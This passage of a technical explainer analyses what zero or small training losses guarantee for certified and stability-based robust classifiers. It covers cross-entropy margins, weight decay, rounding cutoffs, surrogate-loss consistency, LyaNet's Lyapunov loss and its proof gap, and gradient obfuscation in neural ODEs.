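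An exponential is positive at every finite number, so the quantity inside the logarithm is always greater than 1 and the loss is greater than zero. The loss would be zero only if every margin were infinite. The table shows the loss when all margins at an example are equal.

| Every margin | Loss with 2 classes | Loss with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.00672 | 0.0589 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.000409 |
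| 16 | 0.000000113 | 0.00000101 |

Once the cross-entropy loss is small, each extra unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. At a margin of 1, where the hinge loss is zero, ten-class cross-entropy can still be as high as 1.46.

### Why the weights keep growing

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out what this means for training linear classifiers with two classes. The margin here is a weighted sum of the inputs, with its sign reversed for one of the classes. The training data is linearly separable if some choice of weights makes every margin positive. Doubling such weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as desired, so zero is its infimum (its greatest lower bound), but no finite weights attain it.

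Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, follows this path to infinity. At any point in training, adding a small multiple of any separating weights to the current weights raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore never zero at finite weights. But on a smooth loss, gradient descent with small enough steps always makes the slope approach zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

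Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights grow only logarithmically, reaching roughly $\hat w \ln t$ after $t$ steps, where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The smallest margin is then about $\ln t$, and the loss falls like $1/t$. Reaching a smallest margin of 10 therefore takes about $e^5$, or 148, times as many steps as reaching 5. The error in the weights' direction typically shrinks even more slowly, like $1/\ln t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the end point of training by its direction alone, since the weights themselves have no limit.

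The exact rates are for linear classifiers, but the doubling argument also applies to neural networks whose last layer is linear. If such a network has a positive margin on every training example, doubling the last layer's parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, extended the analysis to perturbed inputs. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is easy to calculate. It lowers every margin by ε times the size of the weight vector (its length for ℓ2 perturbations, the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞). Let $d$ be the greatest distance that a separating boundary can keep from all the training examples, measured in the norm of the perturbation. There are two cases:

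- If ε is less than $d$, some weights keep every margin positive even after the worst perturbation. Scaling them up drives the worst-case loss towards zero, which no finite weights attain.
- If ε is greater than $d$, every choice of weights leaves at least one example that a perturbation can push across the boundary. Scaling up makes the loss at that example grow, so the minimum lies at finite weights and is positive. Training then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

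If the worst-case loss levels off well above zero, ε may therefore be too large for the classifier and the data. Even when the loss keeps falling, it can fall slowly. For ℓ2 perturbations, Li and colleagues bound the worst-case loss by a multiple of $\ln^2 t / \big(t\,(d-\varepsilon)^2\big)$, which grows as ε approaches $d$. Their proofs use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins.

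### Weight decay and label smoothing

Two common training techniques stop the margins from growing and so keep the loss further from zero. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, often through a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppose that a two-class model has a single weight $w$, which equals its margin at the only training example, and that the penalty is $0.005w^2$. The total is lowest where the gain from a larger margin balances the penalty, at

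$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = 0.01\,w,$$

which gives $w = 3.36$ and a cross-entropy of 0.034. More training would not lower it.

The effect depends on the training algorithm. AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, plus a small constant $\delta$ that prevents division by zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that the margins under AdamW level off at about $\ln(1/\delta)$. With the usual $\delta = 10^{-8}$, this is 18.4, which corresponds to a loss of about $10^{-8}$. The paper's experiments on a small arithmetic task (adding numbers modulo 31) matched this prediction over many values of $\delta$. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

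Weight size appears to matter mainly through the scale of the scores. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained networks on similar tasks and found that larger weights made them take longer to start doing well on unseen inputs. Dividing the scores by a constant while holding the size of the weights fixed removed 83% of the delay on one task and 89% on another. Dividing the scores had no such effect under squared error, because that loss gives the scores a finite target, which fixes their scale.

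Label smoothing also gives cross-entropy a minimum at finite margins. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is zero when every margin equals ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.51. Larger margins increase the smoothed loss. Its minimum is 0.500, where the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.094.

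A smoothed loss computed from proven margin bounds also isn't always an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee relies on the loss never falling when a competitor's score rises, but a smoothed loss can fall because its target for that competitor is above zero. To use the thresholds below, someone who trains with label smoothing should compute the ordinary cross-entropy separately.

### Losses that reach zero at a finite margin

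Some losses can reach zero. The clipped hinge loss is the hinge loss capped at 1, so every example with a negative margin has a loss of 1. Truncated cross-entropy subtracts a small constant γ from the cross-entropy and replaces negative results with zero. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use it in the theory of LyaNet because their stability argument requires a loss that is zero at a finite point. The table gives the formulas for two classes, with γ = 0.01.

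| Loss | Formula | Zero from margin | Value at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped hinge | $\min(1, \max(0, 1-m))$ | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | $\max(0, \ln(1+e^{-m}) - 0.01)$ | 4.60 | 0.683 |
| Cross-entropy | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | never | 0.693 |

When the margins in these formulas are proven lower bounds, zero loss in any of the first three rows gives a certificate. For truncated cross-entropy, γ must also be below ln 2, because with a larger γ the loss could be zero at a negative margin.

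*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the hinge loss and the certificate match almost exactly. Each unit in its networks outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its incoming vector and a stored vector, plus a constant. Every score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a perturbation of size ε lowers a margin by at most 2ε. With the hinge loss $\max(0, \theta - m)$ and θ = 2ε, the average loss is zero only if every training example has a margin of at least 2ε. An average of zero therefore certifies the whole training set, apart from possible ties at the edge of a perturbation ball.

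A loss that can reach zero may not do so in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with an earlier recipe, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above θ, and the share stayed below 2.5% after a much longer run. The recipe set θ to 80/255, although a certificate at ε = 8/255 needs a margin of only 16/255. The recipe still produced certificates for 33.30% of test images, so many images can be certified even when the hinge loss is positive.

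They also explain why the hinge loss did badly. It is a straight line below the threshold, so when nearly all examples fall there, training only raises the average margin, whatever ε is. Their replacement loss is mainly cross-entropy at first, which keeps pushing margins up, and gradually shifts to a clipped hinge loss, which has zero gradient on misclassified examples. With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose to 40.06%.

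### The same certificate at different losses

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive number $s$ changes the loss without changing any prediction. The two-unit network from the previous section has an IBP lower bound of 0.4 on its margin at ε = 0.1, and rescaling changes this bound to $0.4s$.

| $s$ | Bound on the margin | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.513 |
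| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.0181 |
| 40 | 16 | 0 | 0.00000011 |

The certified hinge loss is zero from $s = 2.5$ onwards, but cross-entropy is never zero. All four networks make the same predictions and have the same certificate. The largest radius IBP can certify is also the same, because rescaling never changes the sign of a bound.

At ε = 0.2, rescaling moves the certified loss and the worst-case loss in opposite directions. The true minimum margin is $0.2s$ and the IBP bound is $-0.2s$, so at any scale $s > 0$ the network is robust but IBP can't verify it. When $s$ rises from 1 to 10, the worst-case cross-entropy falls from 0.598 to 0.127, while the certified cross-entropy rises from 0.798 to 2.13.

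Training often rescales the scores in this way. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that once networks trained on modular arithmetic reached 100% training accuracy, their updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales up the scores. A drop in cross-entropy from 0.001 to 0.0001 late in training may therefore reflect little or no gain in robustness, though some gain is possible because Soudry and colleagues' result implies that the boundary of a linear classifier keeps moving slowly away from the nearest examples.

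### Zeros that come from rounding

Software sometimes reports a cross-entropy of exactly zero because of rounding. Standard code computes $1 + \sum e^{-m_j}$ and then takes the logarithm. The common 32-bit format (fp32) keeps 24 binary digits, so if the sum is smaller than about $2^{-24}$, adding it to 1 gives 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

With two classes, Barron and colleagues put the cutoff at a margin of about 16.6 in fp32. The cutoff is about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, and about 36.7 in fp64, the 64-bit format. Each cutoff is ln 2 times the format's number of binary digits of precision, which is 24 for fp32, 8 for bf16 and 53 for fp64. With more classes, the same cutoffs apply to the combined margin $-\ln \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}$, which is never larger than the smallest margin.

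For example, scores of 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, give two margins of 18 and a combined margin of 17.3. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard functions in the JAX library return zero in fp32. Barron and colleagues avoid this error by never adding the small term to 1 directly, which keeps the loss accurate up to a margin of about 88.

The rounding also damages training, because it sets the gradient for the correct class to zero while the gradients for the other classes stay positive. Prieto and colleagues found that performance on unseen inputs stopped improving once this began, which happened earlier in fp32 than in fp64. In one of Barron and colleagues' runs, test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23% when the margins reached the fp32 cutoff. With the corrected loss, it rose to 85%.

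A reported zero doesn't meet the condition of a theorem that assumes a true zero, but it is usually enough to certify an example. Even in bf16, a reported zero means the true loss is at most about 0.004, far below ln 2, so the example is certified if the loss was computed from valid margin bounds. Rounding can also affect the bounds themselves, which is a separate problem.

### Why a loss below ln 2 is enough

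Let $\underline m_j$ be the proven lower bound on the margin over class $j$ throughout the ball. The certified cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{cert}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

If this loss is below ln 2, the terms $e^{-\underline m_j}$ sum to less than 1. None of them can be negative, so each is below 1, which means every bound $\underline m_j$ is positive and the example is certified for its correct class. A loss of exactly ln 2 isn't enough, because it allows a tie.

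The bounds also cannot provide a certificate when the loss is $\ln K$ or more, where $K$ is the number of classes. The sum has $K-1$ terms. If every bound is positive, each term is below 1, so the loss is below $\ln K$. A loss of $\ln K$ or more therefore means that at least one bound is zero or negative. With ten classes, $\ln K$ is 2.303.

A loss between ln 2 and $\ln K$ doesn't determine whether an example has a certificate. With ten classes, an example whose nine bounds all equal 1 has a certificate, although its loss is 1.46. Another example, with eight bounds of 10 and one of −0.1, has a loss of only 0.745 but no certificate. This happens because cross-entropy adds up contributions from all competitors, while a certificate depends only on the smallest bound. With two classes, there is only one bound and ln 2 equals $\ln K$, so the loss always determines whether an example has a certificate.

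The argument for ln 2 also works for the worst-case loss, if someone can compute it, but it fails for the attack loss, which can be lower.

### From the average loss to the number of certificates

Training software usually reports the average loss. Every example that lacks a certificate from the bounds has a certified loss of at least ln 2, and no example has a negative loss. If $u$ is the share of examples without a certificate, the average is therefore at least $u \ln 2$, which gives

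$$u \;\le\; \frac{\text{mean certified loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples. If their average loss is 0.00001, the losses add up to 0.5. A single uncertified example would contribute at least 0.693, so every example is certified. If the average loss is 0.1, at most 14.4% of the examples lack a certificate.

| Mean certified loss | Sum over 50,000 examples | Most examples that can lack a certificate |
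|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.00005 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 7,213 |

To certify every example this way, the average loss must be below ln 2 divided by the number of examples, here 0.0000139. A display of "0.0000" isn't precise enough, since the actual average could be just under 0.00005, and three examples could then lack a certificate. The average must also be computed on the finished network at the full radius. A running average recorded during training mixes losses from many earlier versions of the network, often at smaller radii.

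The same reasoning applies to other losses. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves the corresponding inequality for two classes, with the worst-case loss averaged over a whole data distribution. The divisor is the loss at a margin of zero, which is 1 for the hinge loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the divisor 1 for two-class cross-entropy as well.

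The averaging bound is simple but often weak. It gives no information when the mean is ln 2 or more, and even below ln 2 it can greatly overestimate the share of examples without a certificate. If every training example had the bound of 0.4 from the two-unit network, all of them would have a certificate, but the mean would be 0.513 and the inequality would still allow up to 74% to lack one. Multiplying the scores by 10 would reduce the 74% to 2.6% without making the network any more robust.

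Counting certificates avoids these problems. The program has already computed the margin bounds to evaluate the loss, so it only needs to check whether each example's smallest bound is positive. Rescaling doesn't change the count, and the check identifies which examples failed, so a stronger verifier can try those again.

Counting certificates also matters when comparing networks, because a network with a lower average loss can have fewer of them. Suppose one two-class network has a certified loss of 0.6 at every training example, so every example has a certificate. A second network has a certified loss of 0.001 at 90% of the examples and 0.8 at the other 10%. Its average loss is only 0.081, but a tenth of its examples have no certificate. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cites a more extreme result from 2012 for ordinary classification. Within a restricted class of models,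 the model with the lowest convex loss can misclassify almost everything even though another model in the class gets almost everything right.

### What consistency theory adds

A surrogate loss is a loss that stands in for the error rate. It is consistent if, for every data distribution, driving the average loss towards its lowest possible value also drives the error rate towards its lowest. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss are both consistent for unperturbed inputs.

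Neither is consistent under perturbation. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) shows that no convex loss of the margin can be consistent when the loss and the error are both measured at the worst point in the ball. (A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.) Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a simple example of this failure in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

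In their example, both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball, and ε is large enough to move any point of that ball to any other. The best possible classifier always predicts the same class and has a worst-case error of 50%. Another classifier has a score of $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else, where a positive score means the first class. Whatever the true label, a perturbation can move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the worst-case error is 100%. But the margin at that point is only $-1/n$, so the worst-case cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{1/n})$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\ln 2$, the lowest value that any classifier can achieve on this data, while the worst-case error stays at 100%.

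Frank and Niles-Weed also prove exactly which losses avoid the problem. A loss φ is consistent under perturbation if and only if, for some margin $a$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\varphi(a) + \varphi(-a)\big) < \varphi(0).$$

Convex losses never satisfy this, because the average of their values at $a$ and $-a$ is at least their value at zero. The clipped hinge loss does, because its values at margins of 1 and −1 are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while its value at zero is 1. In the example above, always predicting the same class with a score of size 1 gives an average clipped hinge loss of 0.5, while the bad classifiers have losses close to 1, so minimising this loss would reject them. The drawback is that the loss is flat at negative margins, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient to training.

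How much the failure matters depends on the data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that the earlier counterexamples relied on a single, atypical distribution. For data that has a probability density, Frank reports that a convex loss such as cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. This condition can fail in less artificial cases, such as when the two classes follow bell curves of equal width on a line and ε is at least half the distance between their centres.

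If differently labelled training examples lie more than 2ε apart, some function classifies every perturbed example correctly, and worst-case cross-entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero rather than being bounded below by ln 2. If the average worst-case cross-entropy of a sequence of classifiers approaches zero, it eventually stays below ln 2 divided by the number of examples. From then on, every classifier in the sequence has zero worst-case error on the training set.

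If the average levels off at a higher value, the theory guarantees much less. For clean inputs, Mao and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the error exceeds its minimum by at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where Δ is the amount by which the average cross-entropy exceeds its minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error. Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that when the loss is the worst-case value of a convex function, no useful bound of this kind can hold for every data distribution for most families of classifiers. Mao and colleagues do obtain such a bound by adding a term to cross-entropy that penalises changes in the scores within the ball.

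## How do stability-based losses promise robust predictions at zero?

Certified training bounds a network's scores over a whole perturbation ball, while stability-based training shapes the path the network's internal state takes to a prediction. If the state moves towards the correct answer fast enough from wherever it is, a small change to the input shifts this path only slightly, and the prediction stays correct. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues turn this idea into a loss in their method, LyaNet, and prove what a loss of zero guarantees.

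### Neural ODEs

In a residual network (ResNet), a common design for image classifiers, each layer adds a correction to a vector called the hidden state. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces these separate corrections with continuous motion. LyaNet uses the form

$$\eta(0) = \phi(x), \qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = f(\eta, x, t), \qquad \hat y(t) = \psi(\eta(t)).$$

The input layer φ sets the starting state. The function $f$, itself a neural network, gives the state's velocity at every moment. The output layer ψ converts the state into scores, and the prediction uses the scores at $t = 1$. A residual network does roughly the same thing in a few large steps, each moving the state by the velocity times the step length.

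To make a prediction, a program called a solver follows the motion numerically. Some solvers take steps of a fixed length, while adaptive solvers estimate their own error and choose the length of each step accordingly. This difference can make an attack's results misleading.

Ordinary training penalises only the loss at $t = 1$ and does not constrain the path before then, so two nearly identical inputs can follow paths that drift apart and end in different classes. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues plot this for a two-dimensional state. After ordinary training, the velocities in some regions point towards the wrong class, and the paths are especially sensitive near their starting points. LyaNet training gives almost the same accuracy on that task, but the velocities point smoothly towards the correct class.

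### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves and reaches zero only where the system should settle. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, the total energy is a Lyapunov function. Engineers use such functions to prove that a system settles without calculating its exact path.

A stronger condition also fixes how fast the quantity $V$ falls:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\kappa V, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

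Under this condition, $e^{\kappa t}V$ has the derivative $e^{\kappa t}(dV/dt + \kappa V)$, which is never positive. It therefore never exceeds its starting value $V(0)$, so $V(t) \le V(0)e^{-\kappa t}$. With κ = 5, $V$ falls to at most 0.67% of its starting value by $t = 1$.

A program can check the inequality at any single state without solving the differential equation, because by the chain rule $dV/dt$ equals the slope of $V$ with respect to the state times the velocity.

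### The Lyapunov loss

Control engineers usually start with a system and search for a Lyapunov function that fits it. LyaNet fixes the function first and trains the system to fit. Its $V_y(\eta)$ is the ordinary supervised loss, $L(\psi(\eta), y)$, that the network would incur if it stopped at state η and predicted from there. The pointwise Lyapunov loss is the amount by which a state violates the decay condition:

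$$\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\partial V_y}{\partial \eta} \cdot f(\eta, x, t) + \kappa V_y(\eta)\Big\}.$$

The full Lyapunov loss integrates this amount along each training input's path from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, then averages over the training set.

Theorem 2 is the zero-loss guarantee from the opening section. If the Lyapunov loss is exactly zero, the supervised loss on every training pair is at most its starting value times $e^{-\kappa t}$. The pointwise loss is continuous and never negative, so if it were positive at some moment, it would be positive for a short while around that moment, and the integral would be positive too. A zero integral therefore means the decay condition holds at every moment along the path, and the exponential bound follows.

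A small example shows what zero requires. Suppose there are two classes and the state is a single number, the margin, which starts at 0. The supervised loss is $V = \ln(1+e^{-\eta})$, and the decay condition becomes a minimum speed:

$$f \ge \kappa\,(1+e^{\eta})\ln(1+e^{-\eta}).$$

With κ = 5, the margin must initially grow at a speed of at least 6.93, and this minimum drops towards 5 as the margin grows. A constant speed of 7 is therefore always enough. It makes the Lyapunov loss exactly zero and gives a final margin of 7 and a final cross-entropy of 0.0009, below the guaranteed bound of 0.0047.

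The Lyapunov loss can be exactly zero at finite scores, even though cross-entropy cannot. The Lyapunov loss measures whether cross-entropy falls fast enough, and over a finite time cross-entropy can fall fast enough without reaching zero.

### Why the theory truncates cross-entropy

The formal theory still uses the truncated cross-entropy from the previous section, with its small constant γ. It requires $V$ to lie between two positive multiples of the distance to a single target state, so $V$ must be zero at the target. Ordinary cross-entropy is never zero at a finite state.

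Truncation doesn't fully solve this problem. The truncated loss $V$ is zero at every state whose cross-entropy is at most γ, and there are usually many such states. The definition requires $V$ to be at least a certain multiple of the distance from the target. All but one of these states are some distance away, so strictly speaking they violate the definition. This barely weakens the guarantee, because the argument with $e^{\kappa t}V$ uses only the decay condition and also works for ordinary cross-entropy. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest setting γ to machine precision and ignoring it in the training algorithms.

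### From fast decay to robustness

Theorem 3 extends the bound to perturbed inputs. Suppose that changing the input by at most ε changes $dV/dt$ by at most $L\varepsilon$ at any given state. The proof takes $L$ to be the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for how strongly $V$ responds to the state and one for how strongly the velocity responds to the input. For the perturbed input, the decay condition weakens to

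$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\kappa V + L\varepsilon.$$

The perturbation can push $V$ up at a rate of $L\varepsilon$, while the decay pulls it down at a rate of κ$V$. The two balance at $V = L\varepsilon/\kappa$, so the damage levels off instead of accumulating. Solving the inequality gives

$$V(1) \;\le\; e^{-\kappa}V(0) + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\kappa}\big).$$

A cross-entropy below ln 2 means a correct prediction. If δ is an upper bound on $e^{-\kappa}V(0)$, the network therefore classifies every input in the perturbation ball correctly when

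$$\delta \le \ln 2 - \frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\kappa}\big).$$

The inequality should be strict, because equality allows a tie. The calculation assumes that the perturbed input starts with the same loss as the clean one. LyaNet's training algorithms ensure this by starting every input at the zero state.

Take κ = 5, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ten classes whose scores start equal. The starting loss is ln 10 = 2.303, so zero Lyapunov loss brings the final loss down to at most 0.0155. Whether that is low enough depends on $L$:

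| $L$ | Most that the perturbation can add | Largest allowed δ | Guarantee with δ = 0.0155? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.63 | yes |
| 50 | 0.312 | 0.38 | yes |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.07 | yes |
| 110 | 0.686 | 0.008 | no |
| 112 | 0.698 | none | no |

When $L$ exceeds about 111, the perturbation alone could add ln 2, so no loss value gives a guarantee. With δ = 0.0155, the limit on $L$ is just under 109.

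Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues describe δ as the cross-entropy of the clean prediction and conclude that more accurate models get stronger guarantees. But their proof requires δ to be at least $e^{-\kappa}V(0)$, so a final loss below that value doesn't strengthen the guarantee. With equal starting scores and a fixed κ, the smallest usable δ is the same for every training example, so the guarantee depends only on $L$.

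LyaNet doesn't control $L$ during training. Raising κ may not help either, because doubling every velocity doubles both κ and $L$ and leaves $L\varepsilon/\kappa$ unchanged. The choice of norm also matters, although a footnote to the proof treats it as arbitrary because any two norms on a finite list of numbers differ by at most a constant factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that factor can be as large as √3072, or about 55. If someone measures $L$ for ℓ2 changes to the input and knows nothing more, the limit of 111 falls to 2.

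### Clean paths and perturbed paths

The loss in Theorem 2 covers only the states that clean training inputs pass through. Theorem 3 needs the decay condition at other states, because a perturbed input follows a different path. In the appendix, the proof of Theorem 2 establishes the condition only along clean paths. The theorem's first conclusion nevertheless describes $V_y$ as an exponentially stabilising function, a property defined over the whole state space. The proof of Theorem 3 then applies the condition at whatever states the perturbed input reaches, including those where it has not been proved.

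The gap can be fatal. In the two-class example, let the input be a single number, with the training example at $x = 0$, and let the velocity be

$$f(\eta, x, t) = 7 + 10(\eta - 7t) + 0.3x.$$

The clean input moves at a constant speed of 7, so the middle term and the Lyapunov loss are always zero. When the input is shifted to $x = -8/255$, the margin falls slightly behind $7t$, the middle term turns negative, and the shortfall compounds, growing roughly like $e^{10t}$. By $t = 1$ the shortfall reaches 20.7, which leaves a margin of −13.7 and a wrong prediction. Here $L$ is at most 0.3, and the formula in Theorem 3 would have put the final loss at no more than 0.0065, but the actual loss is 13.7.

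A zero Lyapunov loss, as the paper defines it, therefore doesn't imply robustness. Robustness does follow if the pointwise loss is zero at every state that perturbed inputs can reach. This condition would rule out the middle term in the example, because the margin would have to keep growing at the minimum speed even after falling behind.

LyaNet's Monte Carlo training algorithm draws states and times at random from a region meant to contain every state the network visits. If the average over that whole region were exactly zero, the condition would hold everywhere in it by continuity, as Theorem 3 requires. LyaNet's other training algorithm, the path-integral algorithm, follows clean inputs, as in the definition of the loss, and checks the decay only between a limited number of time steps. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use it when the state has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, because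 random samples would rarely land near the paths the network takes.

Another approach is to penalise the separation of paths directly. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring paths separate over a fixed period. In the example above, it is 10. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that suppresses large exponents in the early phase of the motion.

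### When the loss is small but positive

The LyaNet paper leaves approximate minimisation to future work, but the calculation behind Theorem 2 extends easily for clean inputs. If one training example has a Lyapunov loss of $\ell$, weighting all times equally, then

$$V(1) \le e^{-\kappa}V(0) + \ell.$$

With κ = 5 and ten classes that start equal, the clean prediction is correct whenever $\ell$ is below 0.678. This guarantee is not very useful, since running the network on the example would also show whether the prediction is correct.

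Suppose the pointwise loss is at most ρ at every state that perturbed inputs reach. Then ρ acts as an additional push, and $L\varepsilon + \rho$ replaces $L\varepsilon$ in the bound. With $L = 10$ and the other numbers as before, the guarantee holds for any ρ below about 3.1, so the condition does not have to hold exactly. However, ρ is a maximum over states, while the training loss is an average over samples, so a large violation in a small region barely changes the training loss. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *FI-ODE* that even zero loss at every sampled state is not necessarily a certificate.

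Generalisation is the other question the paper leaves open. The function $V_y$ depends on the correct label, so nobody can evaluate it for an unlabelled input. The state for a new photograph may move quickly and steadily towards the wrong class.

### LyaNet under attack

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested their networks with ten-step PGD attacks, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 127/255. The table gives error rates on test images. They did not compute certificates from Theorem 3.

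| Dataset and network | Training | Clean error | Error under ℓ∞ attack | Error under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, neural ODE | ordinary | 8.66% | 77.90% | 29.85% |
| | LyaNet | 7.90% | 46.33% | 25.14% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE | ordinary | 18.50% | 75.70% | 38.91% |
| | LyaNet | 17.22% | 58.97% | 38.25% |
| CIFAR-100, neural ODE | ordinary | 41.57% | 92.77% | 81.70% |
| | LyaNet | 41.07% | 91.08% | 81.91% |
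| CIFAR-10, continuous-depth | ordinary | 13.12% | 88.79% | 41.53% |
| | LyaNet | 12.99% | 91.03% | 39.82% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, LyaNet training cut the neural ODE's error by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and by 32 on Fashion-MNIST, although no training run used adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and therefore a hundred-dimensional state, the gain was under 2 points. (LyaNet's clean and ℓ∞ figures there are identical to those printed for an ordinary ResNet-18, so one pair may be a copying error.)

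The continuous-depth network, a larger design closer to a ResNet, did not become more robust to the ℓ∞ attack. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that coarse time steps break the continuous condition that Theorem 3 relies on. The training method may also be the reason, since this network was trained with the path-integral algorithm, which never visits states away from the clean paths. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the architecture changed along with the algorithm.

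In a test that bears more directly on Theorem 2, the researchers stopped the computation early on 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 test images and recorded the loss. The loss fell much faster in the LyaNet-trained networks of both designs, so the training did change the networks' internal dynamics as intended.

### Hidden gradients

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a network with misleading gradients can look robust. Neural ODEs are especially prone to this. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found the problem with their own design in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

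One neural ODE is stable by construction. The weights that drive one half of its state are the negated mirror image of those that drive the other half, which keeps the state from growing. A theorem guarantees that sufficiently close inputs stay close for all time. A ResNet with one such block as its first layer, trained without adversarial examples, classified 91.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. A similar ResNet trained on attacks scored 76.29% and 45.24%.

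They then tried the CW attack, which uses a different loss with more reliable gradients, and SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues used.

| CIFAR-10 network | 20-step PGD | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with one stable block | 62.35% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Fully stable network | 61.62% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| ResNet trained on attacks | 45.24% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

The figures are accuracies, and the apparent advantage of the stable networks disappears under both of the other attacks.

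Huang and colleagues traced the apparent robustness to adaptive solvers. With fixed steps, a network with a stable block had 0% accuracy under PGD, although its clean accuracy stayed above 92%. With an adaptive solver, its accuracy under PGD reached 71.20%. An ordinary neural ODE without the stable design also had 0% with fixed steps and up to 42.69% with adaptive ones, so the apparent robustness depended on the solver with or without the proof of stability. They attribute this to the adaptive solver changing its step lengths slightly as the input changes, which disturbs the gradient that PGD follows.

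None of this contradicts their theorem, which guarantees that some radius is safe without giving its size. The safe radius may be far smaller than 0.031. Theorem 3 of LyaNet gives an explicit radius, but using it requires knowing $L$ and checking the decay condition at the right states. LyaNet reports robustness only against PGD, so the objection applies to it too.

A related method lost its advantage for a different reason. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced SODEF, which makes the internal features of each clean training image a stable resting point. On MNIST, SODEF kept 45.25% accuracy under the PGD attack, versus 1.56% for an ordinary neural ODE. Its developers also added it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained on attacks and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks,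 rose from 53.69% to 57.76%.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found a flaw in that test. Part of the test ran AutoAttack on the original network and passed the resulting images to SODEF. But AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails, so most of those images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues instead passed on the images that came closest to fooling the original network, SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% for the network without SODEF.

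### FxTS-Net

Under exponential decay, $V$ approaches zero but need not reach it. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, ask for fixed-time stability, which means that $V$ reaches exactly zero by a set deadline from any starting point. Their condition is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\alpha_1 V^{1+1/\mu} - \alpha_2 V^{1-1/\mu}, \qquad \mu > 1.$$

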